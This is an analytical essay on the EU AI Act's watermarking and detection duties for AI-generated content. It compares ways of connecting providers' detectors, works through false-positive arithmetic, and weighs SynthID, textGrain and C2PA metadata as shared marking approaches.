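Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens even if the watermark is hard to detect. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of the published SynthID-Text, the detector identified only 39% of marked prose at this length, so it can be more likely to miss than to find a watermark that the Code requires.

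### What "detectable" requires

A provider that marks its output but offers no way to find the mark breaks the law. The European Commission treats marking and detection as two parts of one duty. For every kind of mark, the provider must ensure that people who may encounter the content have a way to detect the mark and can understand the result. Under the Code, the result must also indicate, where feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. The Code lets providers restrict their less reliable text detectors to experts for now.

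Article 50(5) also requires the information to reach people clearly "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". Taken literally, this could mean that everyone who sees an AI image must learn at once that AI made it. Before the Guidelines appeared, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, similarly read Article 50(2) as requiring a label for people as well as a mark for machines.

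In its Guidelines, the Commission chose a narrower reading of Article 50(2). Under that reading, the information a provider owes people is the detector's result, and "first exposure" occurs when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. A person who sees an AI image and never checks it may learn nothing about its origin, even though the provider has complied.

### Labels are the deployer's duty

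Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes without being asked. They must do the same for AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission also includes content that resembles things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened could be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

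Text doesn't need a label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-generated summary without a label once its editor has reviewed it, but a website that posts AI articles with no real review has to label them. The exception covers only the label. The provider must still mark the text it generates, so a watermark in an unlabelled newspaper article doesn't prove that the newspaper broke the law.

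Sometimes Article 50(4) requires nobody to add a label. Suppose the reader made the flood photograph with an AI image generator for fun and sent it to the newspaper. The reader has no duty to label the picture because they used the generator privately. The newspaper doesn't become a deployer by publishing the picture, because it had no control over how the reader used AI. The Commission encourages publishers to inform their audience in such cases, and other laws or professional rules may require a label. Under Article 50, though, the only duty is the generator provider's duty to mark the picture. The newspaper could warn its readers only if it found that mark or recognised the image as AI-made in some other way.

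### The four requirements and the missing numbers

The European Commission defines the four requirements in the Guidelines, and Bontcheva and colleagues turn them into tasks for signatories.

| Requirement | Meaning in the Guidelines | Whose output it concerns | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The marks can be detected, and people can use the results to recognise AI content | The provider's own | Assess whether people can access and understand the results |
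| Reliable | Detection is accurate under normal conditions | The provider's own | Measure error rates for content of different lengths and kinds |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common changes and attacks | The provider's own | Measure performance again after such changes and attacks |
| Interoperable | Marks and detectors work together across systems | All providers' | Use open metadata standards now and link watermark detection by February 2027 |

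All four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as an objective test, so a provider can't call a technique infeasible just because it lacks the staff or skills to use it. No provider has to adopt a technique that is still experimental or not yet on the market. But the state of the art will change, and providers have to update their marks and detectors as it does.

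This limit matters a great deal for text. Bontcheva and colleagues say a mark should withstand ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but a thorough paraphrase removes almost all of SynthID-Text's signal. If no available technique does much better, a provider can argue that its text watermark is as robust as the law requires. That argument would be harder to make for a photograph, which can hold a much stronger watermark.

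Schmitt and colleagues criticised the Act for giving no operational definition of any of the four requirements. A provider can't tell from the Act alone whether its watermark is effective enough or how to measure its robustness. The researchers also found it unclear who decides what is feasible, and when in a system's life. The international standards they examined cover related subjects, such as how an organisation manages AI or tests it for bias, but not how to design or check a mark.

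The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, addresses part of this criticism by specifying what signatories must test and requiring tests before release and regularly afterwards. Signatories must report error rates for different kinds of content and show that their detectors also work on content that isn't theirs. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use internal benchmarks and industry best practice, and the authorities can review the results.

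The Code expressly sets no quantitative measure of effectiveness, and it requires "low error rates" for reliability without giving a number. One provider could set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and another could choose 0.01%. Both could describe their error rates as low, although the second detector would miss more marked text. The Code also doesn't specify whether catching 39% of marked texts would be enough at 200 tokens.

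It makes sense to leave fixed numbers out of the first version, because a single threshold would hardly suit both a long video and a short text, and better techniques could soon make it obsolete. The Code also allows the AI Office to endorse common benchmarks later. Until then, providers don't know exactly what result they need, and outsiders can't easily compare one company's test with another's. Schmitt and colleagues' objection is therefore much weaker on what to measure, but it still applies to what result is good enough.

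### Whether the rules assume universal detection

The European Commission writes that Article 50(2) should enable people to distinguish AI content from other content, such as human-made content, and to verify its origin. The beneficiaries it names include everyone likely to encounter AI content, as well as journalists, researchers, online platforms and public authorities. These people usually don't know which generator to suspect, so a tool that recognises only one company's output falls well short of this aim.

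The duty to provide a detector is much narrower. Measure 2.1 of the Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires each signatory to let people verify whether "their AI system" generated or manipulated the content. Even the Code's optional forensic detection is for identifying the signatory's own output after someone has stripped the mark.

The Code's reliability test shows the gap between the aim and the duty most clearly. Signatories have to test their detectors on their own marked output and on "other content", which may include output from other companies' AI systems. If Anthropic's detector finds no Claude watermark in a text from Gemini, that result is correct and doesn't raise its error rate. A universal detector would have to identify the same text as AI-generated. A provider's detector can therefore score perfectly on this test and still not tell the editor whether a text came from any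 AI system.

Interoperability is the only requirement that extends across providers. The Commission defines it as the ability of marking and detection solutions to work together so that people can detect AI content "regardless of the marking technique(s) deployed by providers of different AI systems". On one reading, this still leaves the law with a goal that its duties can't achieve. A provider controls only its own system and can't add marks that another company left out. The law also requires interoperability only as far as it is feasible. Even if every detector worked with every other, they would find only marks, so they would miss a short pasted paragraph without a watermark and the unmarked output of an open-weight model on a laptop.

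On the other reading, detecting one provider's output is the first stage of a longer plan. The Guidelines let providers rely on their own watermark detectors while no public standard exists, if these work with other companies' detectors. The Commission wants this arrangement to last only until there is a standardised, "provider-agnostic" method, meaning one that works whichever company made the content. Bontcheva and colleagues also say that signatories will introduce interoperability in stages. Signatories must adopt new standards as they appear, where this is feasible and their systems need them. The Code also encourages, but does not require, them to develop detectors that work across several AI systems.

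Car registration works in a similar way. Each owner only has to put a number plate on their own car, but the police can identify almost any car because the plates follow a common format and the records are shared. The C2PA standard has already brought the EU's plan close to this for signed metadata, but watermarks don't yet have a common format or a shared place to check them.

The staged reading fits the documents better. If the EU had wanted only separate detectors, it would have had little reason to require interoperability or to treat those detectors as temporary. But the plan has only one fixed date for watermarks, in February 2027, and the later stages depend on standards that don't exist yet. The plan also aims to make every provider's marks readable, which is a narrower goal than recognising all AI content. The rules therefore have a universal aim but don't require any provider to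 offer universal detection, now or at a later stage.

If the plan works, the editor could check the flood paragraph against many providers' watermarks at once. A reliable positive result would answer the broad question, but a negative one would mean only that the check found none of the marks it could read.

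## The view that separate marks can be joined by interoperable detection

The Code's drafters and the Commission want every provider to keep its own key and method, while the public gets one place to check content. Cash machines work this way. Each bank keeps its own accounts and secrets, and the machine reads the card number, sends a request to the right bank and shows the customer the answer. An editor would likewise submit a suspicious photograph to a checking service without having to know which company's generator might have made it.

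### The case for connecting separate detectors

The plan builds on the text watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each already have. Connecting their detectors requires agreement only on a format for queries and results, whereas replacing all three watermarks with a common one would require agreement on the technology. A provider could later switch to a better watermark without consulting anyone, as long as its detector kept to the common format. Bontcheva and colleagues require any replacement detector to recognise content that the provider marked before the switch.

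Separate keys also limit the damage from a leak. As Hof (2026) explains in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, a leaked key makes both positive and negative results unreliable, because someone with the key could add the mark to human work or remove it from AI content. If every provider has its own key, a leak compromises only one provider's mark. A provider can also check content for others without sharing its key, so thousands of newsrooms could use a detector without adding to the risk of a leak.

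Hof, who writes about the governance of decentralised social networks, also shows why marking alone isn't enough. Suppose 100 companies run the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, and each adds a watermark under its own key to comply with the AI Act. Someone who finds a suspicious post wouldn't know which company to ask, so they would have to check it with 100 different systems. Hof couldn't establish how many companies host open models but thinks there are probably hundreds.

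Connected detectors would solve that problem for every provider that joins.

### What signatories must do by 2 February 2027

Signatories of the Code already have to publish information on how others can connect to their watermark detectors. Under Measure 3.4, they must also implement at least one of four options by 2 February 2027.

| Option | What happens to the editor's file | Who receives it | What somebody has to build first |
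|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A checking service sends it to many detectors | Every provider that the service asks | A standard format for questions and answers |
| Signpost | The service reads a public sign in the content and asks the detector it points to | Usually one provider | A sign that anyone can read, and a list linking signs to detectors |
| Consortium | One shared detector looks for the marks of all members | The consortium | A joint service that any signatory can join |
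| Comparable solution | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Something that connects signatories equally well |

Suppose provider A's image generator made the flood photograph, and the reader sent a screenshot of it, which removed the signed metadata. This time the reader also pasted in a 300-word account that provider B's chatbot wrote. The account is about 400 tokens, which is long enough for the Code to require a watermark.

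### Routing a question to many detectors

The editor uploads the screenshot to a checking service, which a press association or a software company could run. The service first looks for signed metadata and finds none. It then sends the same request to every image detector on its list. Each detector checks the image for its own provider's watermark and returns its result in the standard format. Only Provider A's detector reports a match, so the editor sees a single result pointing to A. IPTC expects the Code to let outside developers build automated tools of this kind, which would work even on images that have lost their metadata.

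The 300-word account goes through the same process, but the editor may learn less from it because providers may reserve their text detectors for experts. A newsroom qualifies, so the editor could apply for access. A member of the public who submitted the same two items might get an answer only about the photograph. OpenAI already makes this distinction. According to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, anyone can use its tools for recognising images and audio from its models, but researchers get access to text detection first.

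Detection results for text are also harder to compare, because each provider chooses its own threshold for a match. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose a common interface through which every provider's detector returns a score with stated error rates. Providers would have to share only the interface and could keep their schemes and keys private.

Routing also sends the content to every provider on the list, which is a problem if the editor's 300 words came from a confidential source. Bontcheva and colleagues require detection services to delete submitted content immediately after the check, and encourage providers to accept a derivative of the content that doesn't reveal its meaning. Even so, the newsroom would have to trust many companies to comply instead of one.

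The number of queries also grows quickly. Checking 1,000 letters with 190 detectors takes 190,000 queries. The Code gives newsrooms and fact-checkers free access without a volume limit, so the providers would bear the cost. Signatories that choose routing therefore have to avoid unnecessary traffic where a signpost already identifies the right detector.

### Reading a signpost first

A signpost identifies the provider, just as the bank number on a card identifies the bank. Signed metadata can already do this, since the Code encourages providers to record the company's name there, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata. The signpost must therefore be in the picture itself. The Code doesn't prescribe a design, but one option could be a second watermark that anyone can read and that carries a short number for the provider. Eight bits would be enough to number 256 providers.

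The checking service would read the number in the screenshot, look it up in a public list and send the image only to provider A's detector, which would look for A's secret watermark. If the detector found it, the editor would have two signs that the image came from A, and no other company would have received the image.

The same procedure is much harder for the 300 words. Nemecek and colleagues describe text watermarks that can carry a short message by having it determine which key the software uses or how it divides the vocabulary. Providers could put a public signpost into text this way, but it would have to use the same free word choices as provider B's own watermark. In the earlier one-layer example, a 400-token text with two equally likely choices at every step had an expected z of 5. If half the tokens carried the signpost and the other half carried B's watermark, each would have an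 expected z of only 2.5. The Code says that an interoperability solution must not make other watermarks less robust, and a page of text, unlike a photograph, may not have enough room to meet that condition.

### A shared detector or something comparable

In the consortium option, several signatories run one detection service together. The editor uploads the file once, and the service reports whether it found any member's mark. Bontcheva and colleagues require such a consortium to accept any other signatory, including small companies, and to protect members' confidential technical information. Its detector must also work with detection services outside the consortium, since the editor would otherwise have to check the file separately with each rival consortium.

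A shared detector is useful mainly because one operator sees all the scores and can set thresholds for the whole group. A router that receives only yes-or-no answers can't do this. But if members hand over their keys, a single break-in could expose all of them, and the protection of separate keys would be lost. The consortium could avoid this by leaving the keys with the members and forwarding detection requests to them, although it would then work much like a router.

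The last option leaves room for other designs, and *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that might qualify. The paper, which comes partly from Meta, describes text detection today as "closed and fragmented". In its design, the provider uses two keys and chooses between them at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for the first key and keeps the second key secret. Any platform could then build the public detector into its own software, and a newsroom could check a letter without sending it anywhere.

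In a dispute, the provider can check the text against both keys. Genuine output should score about equally well under each. Someone who uses the public detector to tamper with a text can see only the public score, so a large gap between the two scores suggests tampering. Using two keys weakens the public signal, however. In the one-layer example, half of the tokens would carry the public pattern, and the expected z from the public detector would be 2.5. The provider could combine the evidence from both keys to get about 3.5, which is still less than the 5 expected from a single key.

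### The arithmetic of many detectors

Whichever design connects them, many detectors also produce many chances of a false alarm. Suppose a person wrote the 300 words and each detector has a 1% false-positive rate. One detector correctly stays silent 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that *n* detectors all stay silent is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

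1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Detectors with a 1% false-positive rate | Chance that at least one flags a human text | Rate each would need to keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 103 | 64% | 0.01% |
| 190 | 85% | 0.005% |

The figure of 190 is only an illustration. It is roughly the number of organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July, and many of them don't run a detector. Even the 103 signatories of the providers' section include companies that generate no text, and some may rely on a shared detector. A router would also send a text only to text detectors. But if each of the hundreds of companies that host open models used its own key, the number could one day exceed 190.

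Independence is a reasonable assumption for watermarks with unrelated keys, since each key amounts to a new set of coin tosses on the same words. It could fail for unusual texts, such as a letter that repeats the same phrases many times. A detector that counts every repetition may be more likely to give such a letter an extreme score, whichever key it uses. False alarms would then cluster on certain letters, and fewer letters would be affected overall. But 190 detectors would still produce an average of 1.9 false alarms per human text, because that average doesn't depend on independence.

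Making every detector stricter would limit false positives, but the detectors would miss more marked text. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1% across 190 detectors, each may wrongly flag only about 0.005% of human texts, or one in 19,000. This raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to 3.9. In the one-layer example, the share of idealised 400-token texts that the right detector catches then falls from nearly all to about 88%. At 200 tokens, it falls from about 90% to 36%.

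Real text offers fewer free choices, so the loss could be more serious. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. If its scores are spread out roughly like those in the one-layer example, it would catch only around a quarter of them at the stricter threshold. This estimate is rough because some passages leave a model far more choice than others, so their scores would vary more. Still, it shows that a watermark can work tolerably well when the editor already suspects ChatGPT but much less well when the editor suspects no particular generator.

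A service that receives actual scores can correct for the number of keys itself. Suppose the highest of the 190 scores is a z of 5. About one human text in three million scores that high under a given key, so the chance of it happening under any of the 190 keys is still less than one in 15,000, and the editor could take the result seriously. A highest z of 3 means very little, since about 23% of human texts would score that high under at least one of the keys. A router that receives only a yes can't tell whether the highest z was 5 or 3.

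The accumulation of false flags across detectors is much less of a problem for photographs, because they have room for a stronger watermark. If each of 190 image detectors wrongly flagged one photograph in a million, together they would wrongly flag about one in 5,000. The view that separate detectors can be joined is therefore much more convincing for the editor's photograph than for the text.

### How a signpost avoids false alarms and becomes a label

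With a signpost, the service doesn't have to run 190 detectors on a human text. It tests for the signpost and stops if it finds none. If the signpost test also had a 1% false-positive rate, a false alarm would require two independent errors, a false signpost detection and a false match from the detector it pointed to. That would happen to about one human text in 10,000, however many providers had joined.

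The same two steps make it easier to miss AI content. If the signpost survives in 80% of marked texts and the right detector finds the watermark in 80% of those, the service catches 64% of marked texts. It could fall back on routing a text to every detector when it finds no signpost, and Measure 3.4 allows for services that support signposts without depending on them. This would recover some of the missed texts but bring back the false alarms, since nearly all human texts also lack a signpost.

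A signpost also gives anyone who finds it grounds to suspect AI before consulting a detector, because only participating generators are supposed to add one. A social media platform that checks millions of images a day might read the signposts on its own computers and never query the detectors they point to. The signpost would then serve as a shared "made by AI" label, although it was meant only to direct people to better evidence.

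The signpost would be a weak label because anyone can read it. A person could keep altering a picture and checking it until the signpost was gone. Provider A's secret watermark might survive, but a checker that relied on the signpost would no longer look for that watermark.

Forged signposts can cause the opposite error. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of the flood could copy A's signpost into it. The service would then query A's detector and find no watermark. The editor would see the same result for an AI image whose secret watermark had faded. A careful service would call this inconclusive, but a platform that read only the signpost would label the real photograph as AI.

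Signed metadata resists forgery because false metadata would need a valid signature. Text has no equally practical protection yet. Milis and colleagues note that researchers have designed text watermarks that anyone can verify and nobody can forge, but some stop working after modest editing and others are impractical for predictable text.

A signpost can also outlast the detector it points to. If provider A closed without replacing its detector, the Code would require it to give the detector to the authorities. The authorities could still check the photograph, but the editor's service might get no reply.

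### Text that has passed through two models

People often use more than one AI on the same text. The reader might have drafted the flood account with ChatGPT and then asked Claude to improve it. Rijo reported on 6 October that OpenAI would start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, so both tools could leave a watermark.

If Claude rewrote every sentence, its word choices would replace ChatGPT's. Anthropic's detector might then find a watermark, and OpenAI's would probably find nothing. A routing service would still correctly report that AI was involved, although the editor wouldn't learn about the first draft. The result would be worse if the second model added no watermark, because its rewrite could erase the only watermark in the text.

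The Code protects metadata better than watermarks in this situation. Where technically feasible, signatories must keep the metadata on content that users feed into their systems, but they have no duty to preserve another provider's watermark. It is hard to see how such a duty could work for text, because Anthropic has no key to detect OpenAI's watermark, and Claude can't keep a pattern of word choices while choosing different words.

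*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, calls the presence of several watermarks in one text "watermark collision" and warns that a strong watermark can drown out a weak one. *Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested such collisions. Open-weight models wrote watermarked texts of up to 128 tokens. A second model then paraphrased the texts, translated them into French and back, or replaced some of the words, adding its own watermark. The two marks generally competed, so that one was easier to detect and the other harder.

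The watermarks in this experiment directly raise the probability of favoured words, whereas one form of SynthID-Text preserves each word's average probability. The texts were also shorter than those the Code requires providers to watermark. The size of the effect may therefore differ for Claude and Gemini, but the reason for the competition applies to them too. Each position in a text holds one word, and a word chosen by the second model is no longer evidence of the first model's watermark.

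Partial rewriting is a particular problem for a service that queries many detectors. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each chose half of the 400 tokens, used the one-layer watermark, and always chose between two equally likely tokens. The expected z would be 2.5 for each detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, each would detect the text a little more than half of the time, and at least one would detect it about 80% of the time. At the stricter rate needed for 190 detectors, each would detect it only about 8% of the time, so the service would miss this entirely AI-generated text about five times in six.

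Adding the two scores gives a combined z of about 3.5, which helps if the editor already suspects these two providers. But a service that has to consider every possible pair among 190 detectors would make 17,955 comparisons, and a human text would produce three or four pairs with a score that high by chance.

*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* suggests reducing the overlap by putting different watermarks in different parts of a document, such as the title, the abstract and the main text. This might suit a workflow that one company controls. It wouldn't help much with the reader's email, where tools from two unconnected companies have worked on the same few paragraphs.

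Nemecek and colleagues say that how to check text from more than one provider's model is an open question. They add that a file's signed metadata and the watermark in its text can conflict after editing. A Word document might contain valid signed metadata from OpenAI and a page of text with Claude's watermark. Both could be accurate because they record different stages of the work, but a checking service needs a rule for explaining them to an editor who expects one answer. The researchers want the common interface to specify how to keep the two kinds of mark consistent, or how to detect when they diverge.

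### Research and preparations before the deadline

Little research existed to guide the people who have to build these connections. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, November 2025) compared the main kinds of text watermark with the AI Act's four requirements and found interoperability "largely untheorised". Researchers had mostly measured whether a detector could find a watermark, whether the watermark survived changes to the text, and whether the text's quality held up. They could test all of this on one watermark at a time, so they had little reason to study how two providers' watermarks would work together. Souverain proposed three dimensions for judging interoperability and concluded that no existing method met all four requirements.

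Seven months later, the Code set a deadline for this barely studied requirement. The drafters left much for others to develop. They mention standards for watermarks and the interfaces to them, public registries that would help developers connect to detectors, and a possible EU repository of recognised technologies. They also encourage cross-provider detectors, some of which could run on a user's own computer.

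Much of this work is meant to take place in a task force of signatories. The European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, partly to share good practice. Its page for signatories, last updated on 18 November, still described the launch as upcoming. The wording may simply be out of date, but neither the Commission nor the signatories appear to have publicised a first meeting.

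There was no visible sign of a working connection between text detectors either. Nemecek and colleagues found in September that no shared detection interface existed. By early December, no one appears to have announced a standard for routing text queries, a registry of text detectors or a public pilot. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check text from their own tools. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Connecting text detectors is of little use while few people can use the individual ones.

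Signatories could still meet the February deadline without giving the editor one place to check. Measure 3.4 lets each signatory choose its own option, so provider A might publish a routing interface while provider B adds signposts, and a checking service would have to support both. The Code requires signatories to make such a service possible, but it doesn't require any of them to build or run it unless they choose the consortium option. Somebody would also have to maintain the list of detectors, remove unreliable ones and decide what to show when two disagree. Hof argues that even willing providers need institutions to make their systems work together, and nobody has yet publicly taken on that role for text watermarks.

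## The view that the industry should share one marking technology

Google is trying to spare the editor a long list of detectors by getting other companies to use its watermark. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID". SynthID is a family of watermarks. SynthID-Text marks text, and Anthropic developed Claude's watermark from it. The others hide a pattern in the pixels of images and video or in the frequencies of a sound recording.

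### The case for a common watermark

A watermark in a photograph has to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. A small company would struggle to develop and test one that does, but it could adopt one that somebody else has already tested. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a test that Google DeepMind's researchers ran on SynthID-O, the variant of the image watermark for partners. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google was testing its own product, so the results may overstate SynthID's advantage, but a company building its own watermark from scratch would probably do worse than either method.

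A common watermark would also save work for the people who check content. In June 2025, AIhub (2025) noted that "model specific" detectors forced users to use several tools, and that researchers were calling for a unified system. More than a year later, the EBU, the alliance of Europe's public broadcasters, was still guiding newsrooms through each company's detector separately.

A shared marking technology becomes more useful with each company that adopts it, because the same detector can then identify that company's content too. When Google announced new partners in May 2026, it acknowledged that marking works at scale only if more companies mark their output (Google, 2026).

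### Who uses SynthID and what they mark with it

NVIDIA was the first partner. In 2025 it began marking videos from a preview of its Cosmos model, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) and its developer interface on 19 May 2026, and to audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* calls this the first time a major rival had put Google's watermark into its own output.

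For more than a year, only selected testers could use a detector that covered several companies. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) describes it as a way to identify content from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

| Company | Use of SynthID | In the public detector, October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio and Gemini's text | Yes, except text |
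| NVIDIA | Video from Cosmos, since 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026, audio since July | Yes |
| Kakao, a South Korean internet company | Joined in May 2026 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices | Joined in May 2026 | Not listed |
| Apple | Named as a partner in July 2026 | "Soon" |

Joining the programme and appearing in the common detector are separate steps. Google named ElevenLabs as a partner in May and again in July, but in October Rijo found only four logos on the detector's front page, none of them ElevenLabs'.

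The detector makes it easier for the editor to check the photograph. If the reader made the picture with ChatGPT and sent a screenshot, the editor could find the watermark with one upload, without guessing which of the four companies to ask. The detector reports whether an image has a watermark, and for video and audio it marks the segments that contain one. Google counts more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

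But the detector's front page includes a warning that it is "not a general AI detector". An image from a company outside the programme gets the same negative result as a photograph from a camera. The editor also cannot check the 300-word account there, because the 20 file formats the detector accepts are all for images, video or audio.

### OpenAI chose a different method for text

For text, OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, instead of extending SynthID. It announced the textGrain watermark on 5 October for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU. Rijo reports that OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. Developers anywhere can switch textGrain on for selected models, and OpenAI plans to release it as open source.

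Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain how the watermark works. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens determine how the software groups the vocabulary and which set of random scores it gives each group. The software makes high-scoring groups more likely, chooses a group, and picks a token from it according to the model's own probabilities. Averaged over the random scores, each token's probability equals the one the model gave it. The detector uses the key to reconstruct the groups and scores, then checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than expected by chance.

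textGrain differs from other watermarks in having a budget that limits how much of the model's randomness the key can use up. Under Aaronson's 2022 proposal, the key fully determines the model's choices, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain leaves some ordinary randomness, which makes answers more varied.

The variety comes with a weaker signal. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied long texts in which people had replaced some of the words. Let *n* be the number of tokens, *ε* the share of positions that still carry the watermark, and *Δ* the probability that the next token is something other than the model's favourite. In the basic version of textGrain, their results mean that detection is possible in the long run only if the first of these quantities grows without limit, while Aaronson's scheme needs only the second to do so:

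textGrain: *n* × *ε*² × *Δ*²

Aaronson's scheme: *n* × *ε*² × *Δ*

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 40% of them still carry the watermark, and the model was 99% sure of its favourite each time. The second quantity is 16, but the first is only 0.16. These are not z-scores, and the theory concerns ever longer texts, so they don't give a detection rate for this one. They do show how the two methods differ when a model has little choice. If *Δ* halves, Aaronson's scheme needs roughly twice as much text to compensate and textGrain roughly four times as much. (The one-layer SynthID example behaves like textGrain in this respect.)

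Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that the loss is avoidable in principle, by constructing a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They also propose a detector that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's but catches edited text more efficiently. These improvements came within weeks of the method's release, so it seems early to settle on one text watermark for the whole industry.

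Editing would remain a weakness whichever company's method the industry adopted. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. New methods are also still appearing, such as the text watermark described in *TextSeal*.

### Why sharing a method doesn't share detection

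Google and Anthropic watermark text with the same method but different keys, so neither company's key can detect the other's watermark. Each developer who builds the published SynthID-Text code into a model and sets up a new key creates another watermark that nobody else can detect.

OpenAI's image checker had a similar limit in May. The company said that the tool covered only OpenAI's own content "at launch" and that it hoped to support checks across the industry in the coming months. The limit was still there on 7 October, when Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, confirmed that the checker recognised only OpenAI's SynthID marks and that Gemini recognised only Google's. OpenAI also states on its help page that the checker is not designed to detect content from other AI services.

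An image from Gemini could therefore pass through OpenAI's checker without a match, even though both companies use SynthID. Only Google's separate detector reads both companies' marks. Since OpenAI's tool can tell an OpenAI watermark from a Google one, the marks must differ, either because the companies have separate keys or because the mark contains a company identifier.

### One secret key for every provider

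In the simplest design for common detection, all providers would embed the same pattern with the same key. A single test would then show whether any participating generator was involved, so false alarms would no longer accumulate across many detectors.

A common key would also help detect text that has passed through two models. If ChatGPT and Claude each generated half of the 400 tokens in the one-layer example, the expected z would be 2.5 on each company's separate detector. With a common key, all the tokens would count towards the same score, and the expected z would be 5. If Claude rewrote the whole of ChatGPT's draft, the new text would carry the same watermark as the draft.

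This works only if the models also divide text into tokens in the same way, because the pattern depends on the tokens. Companies divide text differently, so they would have to agree on one method or base the watermark on whole words or characters. Images don't have this problem because they all consist of pixels.

A shared mark is dangerous because every provider would hold the secret key that protects all the others. Suppose 100 providers each had a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year. If the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one that year would be 63%. After a leak, nobody could rely on any provider's mark until all the providers had changed keys, and content marked before then would remain in doubt. Even without a leak, any provider could forge the common mark, and a positive result wouldn't reveal which company was responsible.

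### A common key with the provider's name in the mark

The mark could also contain a payload, a short message such as a number for the provider. *StealthInk* (2025) distinguishes a zero-bit watermark, which shows only that a text is marked, from a multi-bit watermark, which can help to trace where the text came from. The editor would learn from one detector that AI was involved and which company to ask. Unlike a public signpost, the number would be readable only with the secret key.

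Such a number fits in a photograph, but text has little room for it. One way to include it in text is to give each of 256 providers its own variation of the pattern and have the detector try them all. But that gives a human text 256 chances of matching by accident. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, this single detector would need a threshold about as strict as 190 separate detectors would.

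According to *TextSeal*, older methods that mark finished text by editing it, for example by replacing words with synonyms, carry only one or two bits per sentence. At that rate, it would take four to eight sentences to carry the eight bits needed to tell 256 providers apart.

A payload can also carry more than people want it to. In the comments on his August post, Aaronson agreed that a watermark could record which model wrote a text and perhaps a few more bits, and he found the idea of a timestamp interesting. A commenter, AlexT, predicted that companies would eventually include user IDs if there was enough room. Thirty-three bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's watermark doesn't encode the customer's identity, but outsiders couldn't easily check this because only people with the key can read the payload.

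Adding a number that identifies each provider doesn't make a common key safer either. Any provider that held the key, or anyone who stole it, could put another provider's number into their own images.

### A central service that holds the keys

Google's public detector comes closest to the third design, in which one organisation can read the marks of all its members. Members such as NVIDIA and OpenAI don't need each other's keys. A leak from one member would affect only that member's mark, but a break-in at the detection service could expose every member's mark.

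The service's operator also decides who can check content. Simons points out that Google's detector requires an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks. A press association therefore couldn't connect the public site to its own system to check every incoming photograph, although the Code's drafters have that sort of connection in mind.

Danylo Yakymenko, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, worries that watermarking could help large American companies shut out their rivals. The fear is easier to understand if the shared service belongs to a competitor such as Google, because a new image company would then depend on Google for both the technology and a place in the detector that the public knows. An independent operator, such as the consortium that the Code allows, would ease this problem, but shared technology would still have a second weakness. A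 good way to erase SynthID from images may work on the output of every company that uses it, whoever runs the detector.

### C2PA as a standard that any tool can read

C2PA tools can already read every provider's signed metadata without anyone sharing a secret, which the watermark designs don't allow. The Next Web reports that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, and that it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026.

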